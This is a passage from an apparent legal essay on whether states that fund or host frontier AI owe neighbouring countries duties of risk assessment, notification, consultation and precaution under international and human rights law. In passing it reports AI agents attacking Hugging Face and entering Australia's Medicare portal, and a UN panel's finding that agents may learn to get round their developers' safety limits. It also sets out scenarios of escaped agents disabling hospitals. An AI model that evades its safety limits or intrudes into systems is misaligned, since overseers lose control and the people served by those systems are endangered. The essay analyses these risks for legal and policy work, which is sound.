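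The International Court of Justice's press release *Construction of a Road in Costa Rica along the San Juan River* (2015) reports that the judges unanimously found Costa Rica had broken its duty to assess the risk from the road. But soil from the road made up at most 2 per cent of the river's sediment, and Nicaragua could not prove significant harm. Nicaragua received only a declaration that Costa Rica had acted wrongfully.

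Under the same judgment, a state must always check whether a project risks significant harm to another state, but it has to make a full assessment only if there is such a risk. Costa Rica had made a similar complaint about Nicaragua's dredging of the river. Nicaragua had studied the project in 2006, and experts on both sides later agreed that it would not significantly reduce the flow of water into Costa Rica. The Court held that Nicaragua did not have to make a full assessment or notify Costa Rica, because there was no risk of significant harm.

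The Court said the principle applies generally to planned activities, not only industrial ones, that could do significant harm across a border, although it was discussing the environment. If the principle extends to AI, a government would have to do the assessment even if its own law did not require one, and tests after a model's release would come too late. The Court placed the duty on "the State pursuing the activity". A ministry that commissions a new model is arguably doing that, but a foreign fund with a few per cent of the shares probably isn't.

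### From authorisation to emergency

In *Pulp Mills*, the Court required states to enforce their rules vigilantly, which includes supervising private operators. The law of the sea tribunal applied the same idea to greenhouse gases in a 2024 advisory opinion, holding that a state must have laws, procedures and a means of enforcement, and must make sure that they work. Under the Commission's 2001 articles, a state must authorise the activity at the start and again for any major change, and may have to withdraw its permission if the operator breaks the conditions.

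Where necessary, monitoring must continue for as long as the activity does. This matters more for AI than for a road, because developers update a model after its release and customers connect it to new tools. An assessment of the original version may soon be out of date.

If the assessment confirms a risk of significant harm, the state must notify the countries likely to be affected and consult them in good faith, where that is needed to work out how to prevent the harm. Costa Rica and Nicaragua accepted that this duty exists in general international law. The 2001 articles more specifically require the state to send the technical information it has and to wait up to six months for a reply before deciding whether to authorise the activity. No court has treated the six-month period as a customary rule. Leading AI companies often release a new model in less time than that.

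In its 2015 judgment, the Court did not decide whether Costa Rica should have notified Nicaragua, because the duty to notify depends on the result of an assessment that Costa Rica had never made. A state that never assesses a risk could therefore avoid a separate finding that it failed to warn of it. The 2001 articles partly address this by letting a worried state ask about the risk without waiting to be notified, if it has reasonable grounds and explains them. If the other state replies that there is no significant risk and the worried state isn't satisfied, the two must consult. During the consultations, the state where the activity takes place may have to suspend it for a reasonable period.

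Consultation does not give the affected state a veto. The two states should seek a fair balance of interests, taking into account the benefits of the activity, the cost of prevention and the standards that the affected state applies to similar activities of its own. The last factor would help an affected state that already regulates its own AI companies strictly. If the two cannot agree, the funding state may go ahead, but it must still take the other's interests into account.

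The articles also require contingency plans and, in an emergency, a warning without delay by the fastest means available. The duty to warn was already recognised in *Corfu Channel*, where Albania had failed to warn approaching ships of mines in its waters. In 1986 the Soviet Union acknowledged the Chernobyl accident only after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months after the explosion, states adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents, but there is no such treaty for AI.

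### How much care is enough?

The standard of care rises with the severity of the possible harm. According to the Commission's commentary, ultra-hazardous activities require much more care than ordinary ones, both in designing the rules and in enforcing them. An annual questionnaire might be adequate supervision for a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits, but it would not be enough for a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

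A state must also take stronger precautions as it learns more about a risk. In its 2011 opinion on seabed mining, the law of the sea tribunal noted that precautions once sufficient may become inadequate as science and technology advance. Governments have received many more warnings about frontier AI than they had a few years ago. At the Security Council in September 2026, Yoshua Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent" (The Korea Times, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI supplies the Pentagon, warned in a speech that AI could make decisions people could no longer understand or control (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). These warnings do not prove that the danger is real, but a government that hears one from its own supplier can hardly claim to be unaware of the risk.

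The precautions a state must take also depend on its capacity. The law of the sea tribunal said in 2024 that states with greater capabilities and resources must do more than others, though less capable states must still do whatever they can. The International Court of Justice also took differences in capability into account in its climate opinion. By this standard, the United States would have to do more about AI than Kenya. Spending on frontier AI is some evidence of capacity. A government that can pay $200 million for prototypes would find it hard to argue that it can't afford to have them tested, and a sovereign fund that invests billions can hire specialists to examine a laboratory's security.

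The fourth factor is control. A claimant must show that a state had effective control over harmful conduct to attribute it to that state, but a lesser degree of influence can be enough to require the state to act under due diligence. A contract can give the state the right to see test results, send inspectors and withhold the next payment. These rights can be useful even to a host state whose parliament has not passed an AI law, and they may be the only rights a foreign customer has.

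If due diligence depends only on the rights a government has under its contract, governments could have a reason to ask for weak contracts. As with attribution, they could benefit from keeping their distance. It would be sensible to also consider which rights the government could have obtained when it signed, given its bargaining power. A small country's tax office can't dictate terms to OpenAI, but an investor that supplies much of a laboratory's new money may be able to.

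### Writing the steps into a contract

Suppose a government plans to pay a laboratory to develop a new AI agent for its ministries. Before signing, it could publish an assessment of the harm the agent might do in other countries. The assessment would describe what the agent can do, how it might escape or fall into the wrong hands, what would stop it, and who is most exposed. In the San Juan case, the protected wetlands increased the risk because they were especially sensitive. Hospitals that run old software and have few security staff are similarly vulnerable, and many of them are outside the country buying the agent.

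International law does not clearly require a government to publish the whole assessment. Under the 2001 articles, a state need only give relevant information, where possible, to the public likely to be affected. But publishing the assessment would help the government show that it made one. Costa Rica lost partly because it could not produce the assessment it claimed to have made.

Next, the contract could give independent testers, whom the company did not choose, enough access and time to look for dangerous capabilities and to repeat the tests after each major update. The government could make part of the price depend on the company fixing what they find. This works best before the final payment, while the government still has money to withhold.

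The contract could also require the company to report serious incidents to the ministry within a day or two. The ministry would then have to inform affected states through contacts agreed in advance. That would avoid a delay like the one in the Medicare incident, which Australia heard about almost three months after it happened.

A right to suspend is the strongest of these terms and the hardest to obtain. A right to stop using the agent protects foreigners from the ministry's own mistakes, but not from those of the laboratory's other customers. To reduce that wider risk, the government would need the right to pause the development it is paying for, which a laboratory with plenty of other funding might refuse. The government would also need a replacement ready, because switching the agent off could endanger patients if hospitals depended on it.

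A state that buys an existing product need not do all of this. A health ministry with an ordinary subscription could reasonably rely on tests that a competent regulator or institute has already run, if it checks that they exist and cover the version it is buying. A foreign government investing in the company could ask to see safety results before each instalment and to have the right to stop paying if they are bad. No court has held that either government must take these precautions, but they are modest for governments that would be paying the company anyway.

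### What the rules require today

The European Union has the most extensive binding powers over general-purpose models. Under its *AI Act* (2024), companies that offer the most powerful models in the EU must test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model with the help of independent experts, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

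These powers cover several of the steps, but they mainly protect Europe. The Act requires companies to assess systemic risks "at Union level", which does not clearly include possible harm in Kenya. It also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which leaves out many of the contracts in which governments are most closely involved.

In the United States, the most detailed rules come from the states. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and does not limit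 the victims to Californians or Americans. The law does not require developers to get the state's permission before a release. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The federal government has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. Forbes (2026) reported in *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit (2026) in *'Robust Internal Control'*.

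*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a declaration by 20 countries and the European Union on 21 September 2026, is more ambitious but equally unenforceable. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and ensure that all regions have access to trusted evaluation. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

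These requests resemble the steps of due diligence, especially testing, notification and consultation. But the Call does not mention public contracts or investment, so it includes no request that signatories such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates attach safety conditions to their own money. It also leaves the capability thresholds undefined, as the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted. In November, governments and companies meeting in Paris pledged to test the most powerful models and share warnings about serious incidents, according to *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026).

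Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He is quoted in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* as saying that the EU and the American government could already hold developers liable by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking. His criticism is also fair under the due diligence standard, since a state must enforce suitable laws as well as have them.

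### Washington at the Security Council

Two days after the Call appeared, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" over AI (MeriTalk, *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*). He had rejected centralised control by international bodies in the same terms at an earlier Council meeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

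Kratsios supported dialogue between governments and the sharing of best practices. But he described his government's "primary responsibility" as ensuring that AI benefits American citizens and protects their liberty, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He said Americans' representatives would regulate on their behalf, and he advised other governments to do the same for their own people (Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026)).

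Other permanent members took a different view. France wanted an international framework, and the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not leave protecting the public to technology companies. China's ambassador called for emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, Hürriyet Daily News reported.

The American position is compatible with the no-harm rule in one respect, because the rule does not require a global regulator. Each state owes the duty separately and can largely choose how to fulfil it. A state that calls its citizens a primary responsibility also does not deny that it has other responsibilities. In his speech, Kratsios was therefore objecting to new institutions and not to the customary rule, which the United States itself relied on against Canada over the smelter at Trail.

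His advice to other governments is less convincing. Kenya's parliament can regulate how Kenyans use AI, but it can't inspect a laboratory in California or order it to improve its security. If a model made there contributes to an epidemic, Kenya's AI law won't stop the virus from reaching Kenya. The duty of prevention exists for cases like this, where people in one country are at risk and another country has the power to reduce that risk.

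The American refusal may still affect how much the rule requires. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice said that standards relevant to due diligence can come from non-binding texts as well as treaties. If most countries adopted the Call's standards, a court might use them to judge what a careful government should do about AI. A court would find this harder while the United States, the leading host state, openly rejects international standards.

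### Does this meet the standard?

A government defending current practice would first argue that it is free to choose how to meet its obligations. The Court has left the content of an impact assessment to each state, so nobody can insist on a particular form or a new licensing office. The United States could point to the measures Kratsios listed, including testing new capabilities with the leading laboratories and setting up clearinghouses to coordinate the repair of software flaws. It could also cite U.S. state laws, because international law treats the conduct of California's officials as that of the United States.

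The United States could also argue that precautions taken for Americans protect everyone else, because a model that refuses to help a terrorist in the United States will also refuse to help one abroad. This is largely true of safeguards built into the model, and it is the best argument that existing tests satisfy much of the duty even though they were not designed to protect foreigners.

The argument is weaker when some countries are more exposed than others. American power companies may receive a fix for a newly discovered flaw weeks before companies elsewhere learn of the flaw. An assessment limited to the United States would miss the danger to other countries during those weeks. However good domestic testing is, it is no substitute for warning other countries to prepare.

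Voluntary measures are also hard to reconcile with the requirement to regulate and enforce. A company can leave a voluntary accord when it becomes expensive, and the accord gives the government no way to penalize it for leaving. Voluntary cooperation may work better for testing, because a cooperative laboratory may reveal more than one preparing for a lawsuit, but a state would still need a way to deal with a laboratory that refused to cooperate.

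Neither the EU nor the United States has a general legal requirement to assess the harm a frontier model could do abroad and notify the countries at risk. If the no-harm rule covers AI, this is the weakest point in the practice of both. The EU comes closer to the rule's standard on regulation and enforcement, while the American federal government relies mostly on cooperation and general law.

### Secrecy

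Governments have good reasons not to publish everything about an AI system. A detailed notice could reveal a military capability or a company's trade secrets, or help attackers. For example, if a laboratory finds that its model can break into a common type of hospital server, a full report to every government would probably leak before all the hospitals had patched their servers.

The 2001 articles let a state withhold information that is vital to its national security or that would reveal industrial secrets, but the state must cooperate in good faith and provide as much as it can. It could, for example, warn other countries that a certain kind of server needs urgent repair without explaining how the model attacks it. The treaty on nuclear accidents similarly requires notice of serious reactor accidents but lets the state concerned decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

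Current confidentiality rules are less helpful to foreign governments. The EU's AI Act allows but does not require the European Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. A California law exempts incident reports from the state's public records law and lets officials share them with the federal government and state agencies, but it does not mention foreign authorities.

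Secrecy also makes it harder for other countries to ask for information. Under the 2001 articles, a state must give reasonable grounds for its concern when it asks to be consulted, and it may be unable to do so if it does not know that a contract exists. The Intercept obtained the Pentagon's prototype contracts only by going to court. A short public notice of each large AI contract, stating its purpose and the safety tests it requires, would reveal little to an enemy and give other governments a basis for their questions.

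The United States has already accepted that some warnings should be shared with other countries. The Korea Times reported that before Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the two governments discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that Washington announced a channel for such incidents on 25 September. If Washington can warn its main rival, secrecy alone does not justify refusing similar warnings to Australia or Kenya. But a channel limited to national security incidents might not have covered the entry into Australia's Medicare portal.

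## How likely must a catastrophe be before the duty applies?

International law sets no minimum probability. The no-harm rule applies when there is a risk of significant harm, and a small chance can be enough if the harm would be disastrous. But a government could accept every earlier ruling on cross-border air and river pollution and still argue that an AI catastrophe is too improbable for the law to cover. That argument needs an answer because expert estimates of the probability differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

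### Probability and severity together

In its 2001 articles the International Law Commission defined risk to include a high probability of significant harm and "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". Its commentary treats these as two ends of a spectrum. A factory whose waste will almost certainly poison a neighbour's fishing grounds is at one end, and a nuclear power station, which will probably never melt down, is near the other. The combined effect of the probability and magnitude of harm has to reach a significant level, an idea the Commission took from a 1990 United Nations code on accidents that pollute shared rivers and lakes.

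The Commission wanted a threshold so that states would not owe these duties for virtually everything they allow. It therefore excluded activities with a very low probability of causing harm that would be significant but not disastrous. It did not say whether the duties apply when the probability is very low and the harm would be disastrous, which is how a sceptical government would describe the risk of an AI catastrophe. Such a risk could still qualify, because the test considers probability and severity together, but the commentary gives no minimum probability.

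According to the International Law Commission, whether an activity carried a risk depends on what an informed observer could have foreseen. A disaster does not prove that there was a risk beforehand if no such observer could have seen it coming. A state may also have been running a risk in the legal sense even though its officials underestimated or missed the danger. An activity that was safe at first can become risky later. The commentary gives the example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake. An AI model could likewise become a risk after its release.

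The Commission wanted an objective test, but Pemmaraju, who led the final stage of the work, acknowledges that an assessment based on uncertain science was "bound to be subjective". Partly for that reason, the Commission did not propose a uniform procedure. Its members expected states to argue mostly about the facts, meaning the nature and size of the risk, and generally agreed to include compulsory fact-finding. A fact-finding commission could help in a dispute over AI if it could see the laboratory's test results. But the articles are not a treaty, so no state has to accept such a commission.

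In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice followed the law of the sea tribunal, ITLOS (2024), in combining probability with severity. Probability helps to decide whether the duty applies at all and, if so, how much care the state must take. The Court included risks that today's activities may create in the long term.

The Court also held that many states and companies can create a significant risk together even if each contribution looks insignificant on its own. If ten laboratories each train a model with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one model causes a catastrophe is about 1 in 1,000. A government that assessed each model separately would miss this combined risk.

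### When nobody knows the probability

In its 2011 opinion on seabed mining, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that a sponsoring state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", even when the scientific evidence is still insufficient. The tribunal took the same approach to greenhouse gases in its 2024 opinion and did not require sufficient evidence of either the probability or the severity of the harm. In 2025 the International Court of Justice adopted the phrase about plausible indications for threats of serious or irreversible harm, as Jutta Brunnée notes on Völkerrechtsblog.

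This is a low threshold, but none of these opinions gives a test for what makes an indication plausible. This hardly mattered in the climate case, because the Court considered the risk indisputably established. A claimant in an AI case would have to rely much more on showing that the indications of risk are plausible.

A state also cannot avoid the duty by choosing not to investigate the risk. The International Court of Justice requires states to actively seek the scientific information they need to judge the probability and seriousness of harm, although a state that lacks the capacity may have an excuse. The International Law Commission also set out a continuing duty to identify dangerous activities. If these rules extend to AI, a rich host state that has never asked a laboratory for its test results could not rely on its lack of evidence.

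### What expected deaths can and cannot tell a court

Even a small probability of catastrophe can matter when the potential death toll is large. Suppose an AI project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 1 per cent of the world's 8 billion people, or 80 million. The *expected deaths* are 80 million divided by 10,000, or 8,000. This is the average toll over many repetitions of the same gamble, each of which would kill either 80 million people or nobody.

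The result changes in proportion to the probability:

| Chance of killing 80 million people | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 800,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 80 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.08 |

The total risk also depends on the period. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 each year for 50 years, the total chance is about 1 in 200, and the expected deaths rise to about 400,000.

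No court uses this calculation as a rule. The result depends on the probability, which is usually what the parties disagree about. If one expert witness says 1 in 100 and another says 1 in 1 million, the judge cannot use the calculation to decide whom to believe. For nuclear reactors, American regulators use a benchmark of one severe accident to the core in 10,000 years of operation, and engineers can compare their estimates with decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail. There are no comparable records of AI systems causing mass deaths.

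Two risks with the same expected deaths can also differ in ways that might matter to a court. A 1 in 1 million chance of killing everyone alive also comes to 8,000 expected deaths, but that catastrophe would leave nobody to recover or claim compensation. The calculation leaves out the cost of reducing the risk, although due diligence depends on what a state can reasonably do. And anyone could object to any project by imagining a disaster so large that even a tiny probability produces many expected deaths. Whether a government wrongs people merely by exposing them to such a chance is a separate moral question.

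### The precautionary principle

Under the *precautionary principle*, governments should not use a lack of scientific certainty as a reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. The version usually cited, Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, refers to "cost-effective measures" and calls on states to act according to their capabilities. This weak form of the principle rules out uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, but it does not specify what a government must do.

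In its strong form, the precautionary principle bars an activity until its proponents show that it is safe. The World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, comes close to this when it says that activities should not proceed if their possible harmful effects are not fully understood. The Charter is not binding, and the United States voted against it. In the pulp mills case, Argentina similarly argued that Uruguay should have to prove the mills were safe. The International Court of Justice accepted that precaution might be relevant to interpreting the treaty between the two countries, but not that it reversed the burden of proof.

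States disagree about whether even the weak form of precaution is customary law. In a trade dispute over hormone-treated beef in the 1990s, the European Community argued that it was, while the United States called precaution only an "approach". The World Trade Organization's appeal body declined to decide. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a "trend" towards making precaution part of customary law, and in 2024 it quoted that remark without saying that the trend was complete. In 2025 the International Court of Justice listed precaution among the principles that guide how states interpret and apply other rules. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that precaution is a general principle of law which, together with the right to life, obliges states to regulate AI, but concedes that its exact legal scope is still debated.

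The dispute over custom matters less under the no-harm rule because both courts consider precaution an integral part of due diligence, so a claimant that has shown the rule applies does not have to prove a second customary rule. However, the opinions and Principle 15 are about the environment, which makes them difficult to apply to AI, and the no-harm rule itself has the same problem.

### Black holes at CERN

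Courts have heard claims that a publicly funded project might destroy the Earth. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, belongs to its member states, which pay for most of its work. Before it switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, opponents claimed that collisions could create tiny black holes that would grow and swallow the planet. Some also feared *strangelets*, a hypothetical form of matter that might turn ordinary matter into more strangelets.

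Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth at even higher energies for billions of years. The critics reasonably answered that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would shoot straight through the planet, while one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano then looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast ones. Old stars of both kinds still exist, so cosmic rays are not making black holes that could quickly destroy the Earth. A safety review for CERN concluded in 2008 that the collider posed no danger.

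Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho, who opposed the project, sued in Hawaii to stop it until a further safety review was done. One of the defendants was the US government, which had contributed $531 million to the collider and its experiments. The judge dismissed the case partly because this was less than a tenth of the cost and the United States did not control the project. In 2010 an appeals court found Wagner's fear too speculative to give him the right to sue, and added that the United States was only an observer on CERN's council. Both rulings applied American law, but they show how a state that funds a small part of a project might defend itself.

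Germany had a closer connection, since it paid about a fifth of CERN's budget and voted on its council. A German citizen asked the courts to make her government act against the experiments, arguing that it had a constitutional duty to protect her life. The lower courts refused, and in February 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up her complaint.

The German court required the claimant to give a coherent account of how the experiments could cause the harm, but did not ask her for a probability. She had to address the scientific arguments against her, and general distrust of the laws of physics was not enough. However large the alleged disaster, she still had to show at least a conceivable link between the experiments and the end of the Earth. The court reasoned that otherwise people could stop any research by warning of a large enough disaster.

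This seems a sensible answer to the problem with expected deaths. Before anyone multiplies a disaster's size by its probability, a claimant has to give a credible reason to think it could happen. But *Probing the Improbable* (2010), by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, identifies a weakness in this answer. If scientists calculate that the chance of a disaster is 1 in 1 billion, the chance that they have made a mistake is much larger, so most of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that they are wrong. The paper's point is that an extremely small estimate can be no more reliable than the argument behind it, not that the collider was dangerous.

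### Is AI a similar case?

People who warn of an AI catastrophe are in some ways in the same position as CERN's opponents, because nobody has seen the event they fear. Critics can fairly say that several unprecedented steps lie between an AI agent breaking into a company's servers and one killing millions of people. The black hole theory was in one respect easier to test, because physicists could work out what it implied for old stars and check whether those stars were still there.

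But CERN's opponents had very little support among specialists, whereas many leading AI researchers and some heads of AI companies regard an AI catastrophe as a real possibility. There is also evidence from working systems. According to Lianhe Zaobao, the UN's scientific panel concluded from the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face that agents may become able to understand and get round their developers' safety limits. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it recommended several layers of protection, as in aviation and nuclear power, including limits on an agent's tools and a way to cut it off.

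AI developers also have no equivalent of the evidence from cosmic rays, which have struck old stars for billions of years without destroying them. Advanced AI agents have no such natural record to show that they are safe.

With this evidence, a claimant could probably meet the German court's requirement of a conceivable link, at least for AI in general. But a complaint about a government's funding would have to concern a particular model or laboratory, and it would be harder to show that a particular model could cause a catastrophe. Results from the laboratory's own tests would help most. A complaint that cited only famous scientists' fears would be much closer to the one the German court turned away.

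### What do the experts estimate?

The best-known surveys are several years old, and they do not agree. The largest was by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences in late 2023. It asked some of them how likely advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and their median answer was 5 per cent. It asked others about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control AI, and their median answer was 10 per cent. These figures cannot both be right, because losing control is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined.

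In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars. They exchanged arguments for months and were rewarded for good reasoning. The AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent, or about 1 in 260. For a catastrophe in which AI killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12 per cent and about 2 per cent respectively.

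The institute later brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. After about eight weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. Neither group had changed its estimate much. The sceptics generally expected AI to change the world more slowly and thought such an extraordinary claim needed stronger evidence.

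Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in September 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", a phrase that could cover many outcomes besides mass deaths.

These estimates differ partly because the questions cover different outcomes and periods, and partly because different people answered them. About 85 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not reply, and those who did may have been more interested in the risk. Researchers know the technology but may overrate its importance. Superforecasters have earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has a track record of predicting global catastrophes.

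Such surveys are also easy to misreport. Druzin and colleagues treat respondents to two separate surveys, both cited in their footnotes, as one group. They write that over a third of AI researchers in a 2022 survey thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, and that these respondents put the odds of extinction at 10 per cent or more.

None of these estimates would be good evidence in court of the exact probability. They also predate the incidents of summer 2026, and they are about AI as a whole, not a model that a particular government has funded. But even the sceptics' figure of 0.12 per cent is about 1 in 830, and such a chance of killing everyone alive would mean nearly 10 million expected deaths. A government could fairly object that people are bad at judging very small probabilities, so a sceptic who says 1 in 830 may really mean "almost certainly not". It would still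 need a reason to think that the true chance is negligible. Without one, the disagreement between 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent is much more about how much care to take than about whether there is a risk.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

The best-known criticism of the precautionary principle comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. He argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form is paralysing, because almost every choice carries some risk of serious harm, including the choice to regulate. A government that took the strong form literally could neither fund AI research nor stop it. If AI would help researchers find a cure for a disease two years sooner, stopping the research would lead to more deaths from that disease.

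This argument succeeds against the strong form, but the courts have not adopted that form. The International Court of Justice has also recognised that a remedy can be dangerous. It expects states to share information partly to reduce the risk that measures against climate change will themselves cause significant cross-border harm. A state would therefore have to consider the risks of delaying AI as well as those of continuing.

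Defenders of precaution reply that it applies only to serious or irreversible harm with a plausible mechanism. Sunstein himself accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes. Requiring a mechanism excludes many imaginary dangers, as the German court's decision shows. Irreversibility is a less helpful test than it seems, because the death of a patient waiting for a cure is also irreversible. However, a government can end a delay when it learns that the technology is safe, and medical research continues in the meantime, but nobody can undo human extinction or recall a pathogen that has spread around the world.

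The evidence a government needs should also depend on what it is asked to do. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release may take only weeks and delay few cures, so plausible signs of a catastrophe are enough to justify it. A ban on training larger models could delay much more, so a government would want stronger evidence before imposing one, such as tests showing that a model escapes its controls and that the laboratory cannot prevent it.

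## Do human rights protect people in other countries?

The no-harm rule protects people only through their governments. If an AI model built abroad shuts down a hospital in Nairobi and patients die, Kenya can complain to the state responsible, but the patients' families cannot. Human rights treaties give rights to individuals, though mainly against the government that rules them. Lawyers sometimes call a state's duties to individuals in another country "diagonal", as in EJIL: Talk!'s *The Rise of Environmental Law in International Dispute Resolution*.

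Human rights bodies disagree about whether a state owes duties to people in other countries. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights and a United Nations committee have accepted such duties for environmental harm, while the European Court of Human Rights has refused to extend them to climate change. None of the three has ruled on AI.

### The duty to protect life

The right to life forbids a state to kill people arbitrarily. It also requires the state to take reasonable steps to protect people from other dangers, including those from private companies and natural disasters. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible for the deaths of nine members of a family who lived beside a rubbish tip in Istanbul. Methane from the tip had exploded two years after an expert report warned the authorities that it could.

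That family lived in Turkey. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state must secure the rights of everyone "within [its] jurisdiction", and other human rights treaties have similar wording. People on a state's own territory nearly always meet this condition. People abroad meet it only in a few exceptional cases recognised by the European Court, which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights summarised in 2017. One is when the state controls the foreign area, for example through military occupation. Another is when it controls the person, for instance by arresting them, and a third is when it exercises public powers there with the local government's consent.

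These exceptions are narrow. In 1999 NATO aircraft bombed a television station in Belgrade and killed 16 people. The European Court dismissed the case against 17 NATO members in 2001, because being hit by a state's bomb did not by itself bring the victims within that state's jurisdiction. In 2025 the court took a broader view of Russia's attacks in Ukraine, but both cases involved military operations, which are very different from building an AI model in an office.

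### Control over the source of the harm

The Inter-American Court, whose member states are mostly in Latin America, found a different basis for jurisdiction in its 2017 advisory opinion. Colombia had asked about large construction projects in the Caribbean, which it feared would damage the environment across borders and harm people throughout the region (Papantoniou, 2018). No human rights tribunal had considered cross-border environmental harm before, according to the American Society of International Law's note *Inter-American Court of Human Rights’ Advisory Opinion on the Environment*.

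The Inter-American Court began with the text of the American Convention on Human Rights. An early draft had protected people in a state's territory "and subject to" its jurisdiction, but the drafters removed the reference to territory. The court still thought that jurisdiction over people abroad should be exceptional. But it reasoned that the state where a dangerous activity takes place has effective control over that activity and can prevent the harm. People abroad therefore come under that state's jurisdiction if there is a causal link between what happened on its territory and the violation of their rights. The state has to control the source of the harm, not the victim or the place where the victim lives.

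The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, a group of independent experts, adopted this test in *Sacchi v. Argentina* in 2021. Sixteen children from around the world had complained that Argentina and four other countries were doing too little about climate change. The Committee found that Argentina had effective control over emissions on its territory because it could regulate the activities that caused them and enforce the rules. The harm also had to be reasonably foreseeable, and the Committee found that it was, because Argentina had known about climate change for decades and had signed the climate treaties. The Committee also found that other countries' emissions did not excuse Argentina's.

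The children still lost because they had not first tried the national courts, according to University College Cork's *Case Law Database*. Neither the Committee's decisions nor the Inter-American Court's opinion is binding in the way a court's judgment is.

Under this test, the Nairobi patients would have a good argument against the state that hosts the laboratory, because it can regulate the laboratory just as Argentina can regulate its power stations. Causation could be easier to prove than in Argentina's case, since investigators may be able to trace a rogue model to one company, whereas nobody can trace a particular heatwave to Argentina. Foreseeability would be harder to prove. Scientists had agreed about greenhouse gases for decades, but experts still disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is.

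### Why the European Court refused

Six young people in Portugal asked the European Court of Human Rights to take a similar step when they sued Portugal and 32 other states over heatwaves, wildfires and the worse effects of climate change still to come. According to the court's ruling in *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), UN experts on human rights and the environment supported them, arguing that a state that controls the source of cross-border harm can owe duties to the victims.

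In April 2024 the court dismissed the whole case. The applicants lived in Portugal and were within its jurisdiction, but they had not tried the Portuguese courts first. They were outside the jurisdiction of the other states. The court accepted that those states could control the emissions on their territory, but it required control over the applicants themselves, not just an effect on their interests. Otherwise, it warned, states would owe duties to people almost anywhere in the world. Verfassungsblog's *States' Extraterritorial Jurisdiction for Climate-Related Impacts* (2024) considers the decision consistent with the court's earlier cases, but says it exposes a gap in protection and a mismatch with the other two bodies.

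The European Court limited its ruling to climate change and expressly left aside other questions of jurisdiction abroad, such as those that "more localised transboundary environmental harm" might raise. A claim about AI is therefore still possible. If an escaped AI agent disabled the hospitals of one neighbouring country, lawyers could compare the attack to a factory poisoning a river across the border. A worldwide epidemic would be much more like climate change, and judging by its reasoning, the court would probably reject a claim from foreigners in that case.

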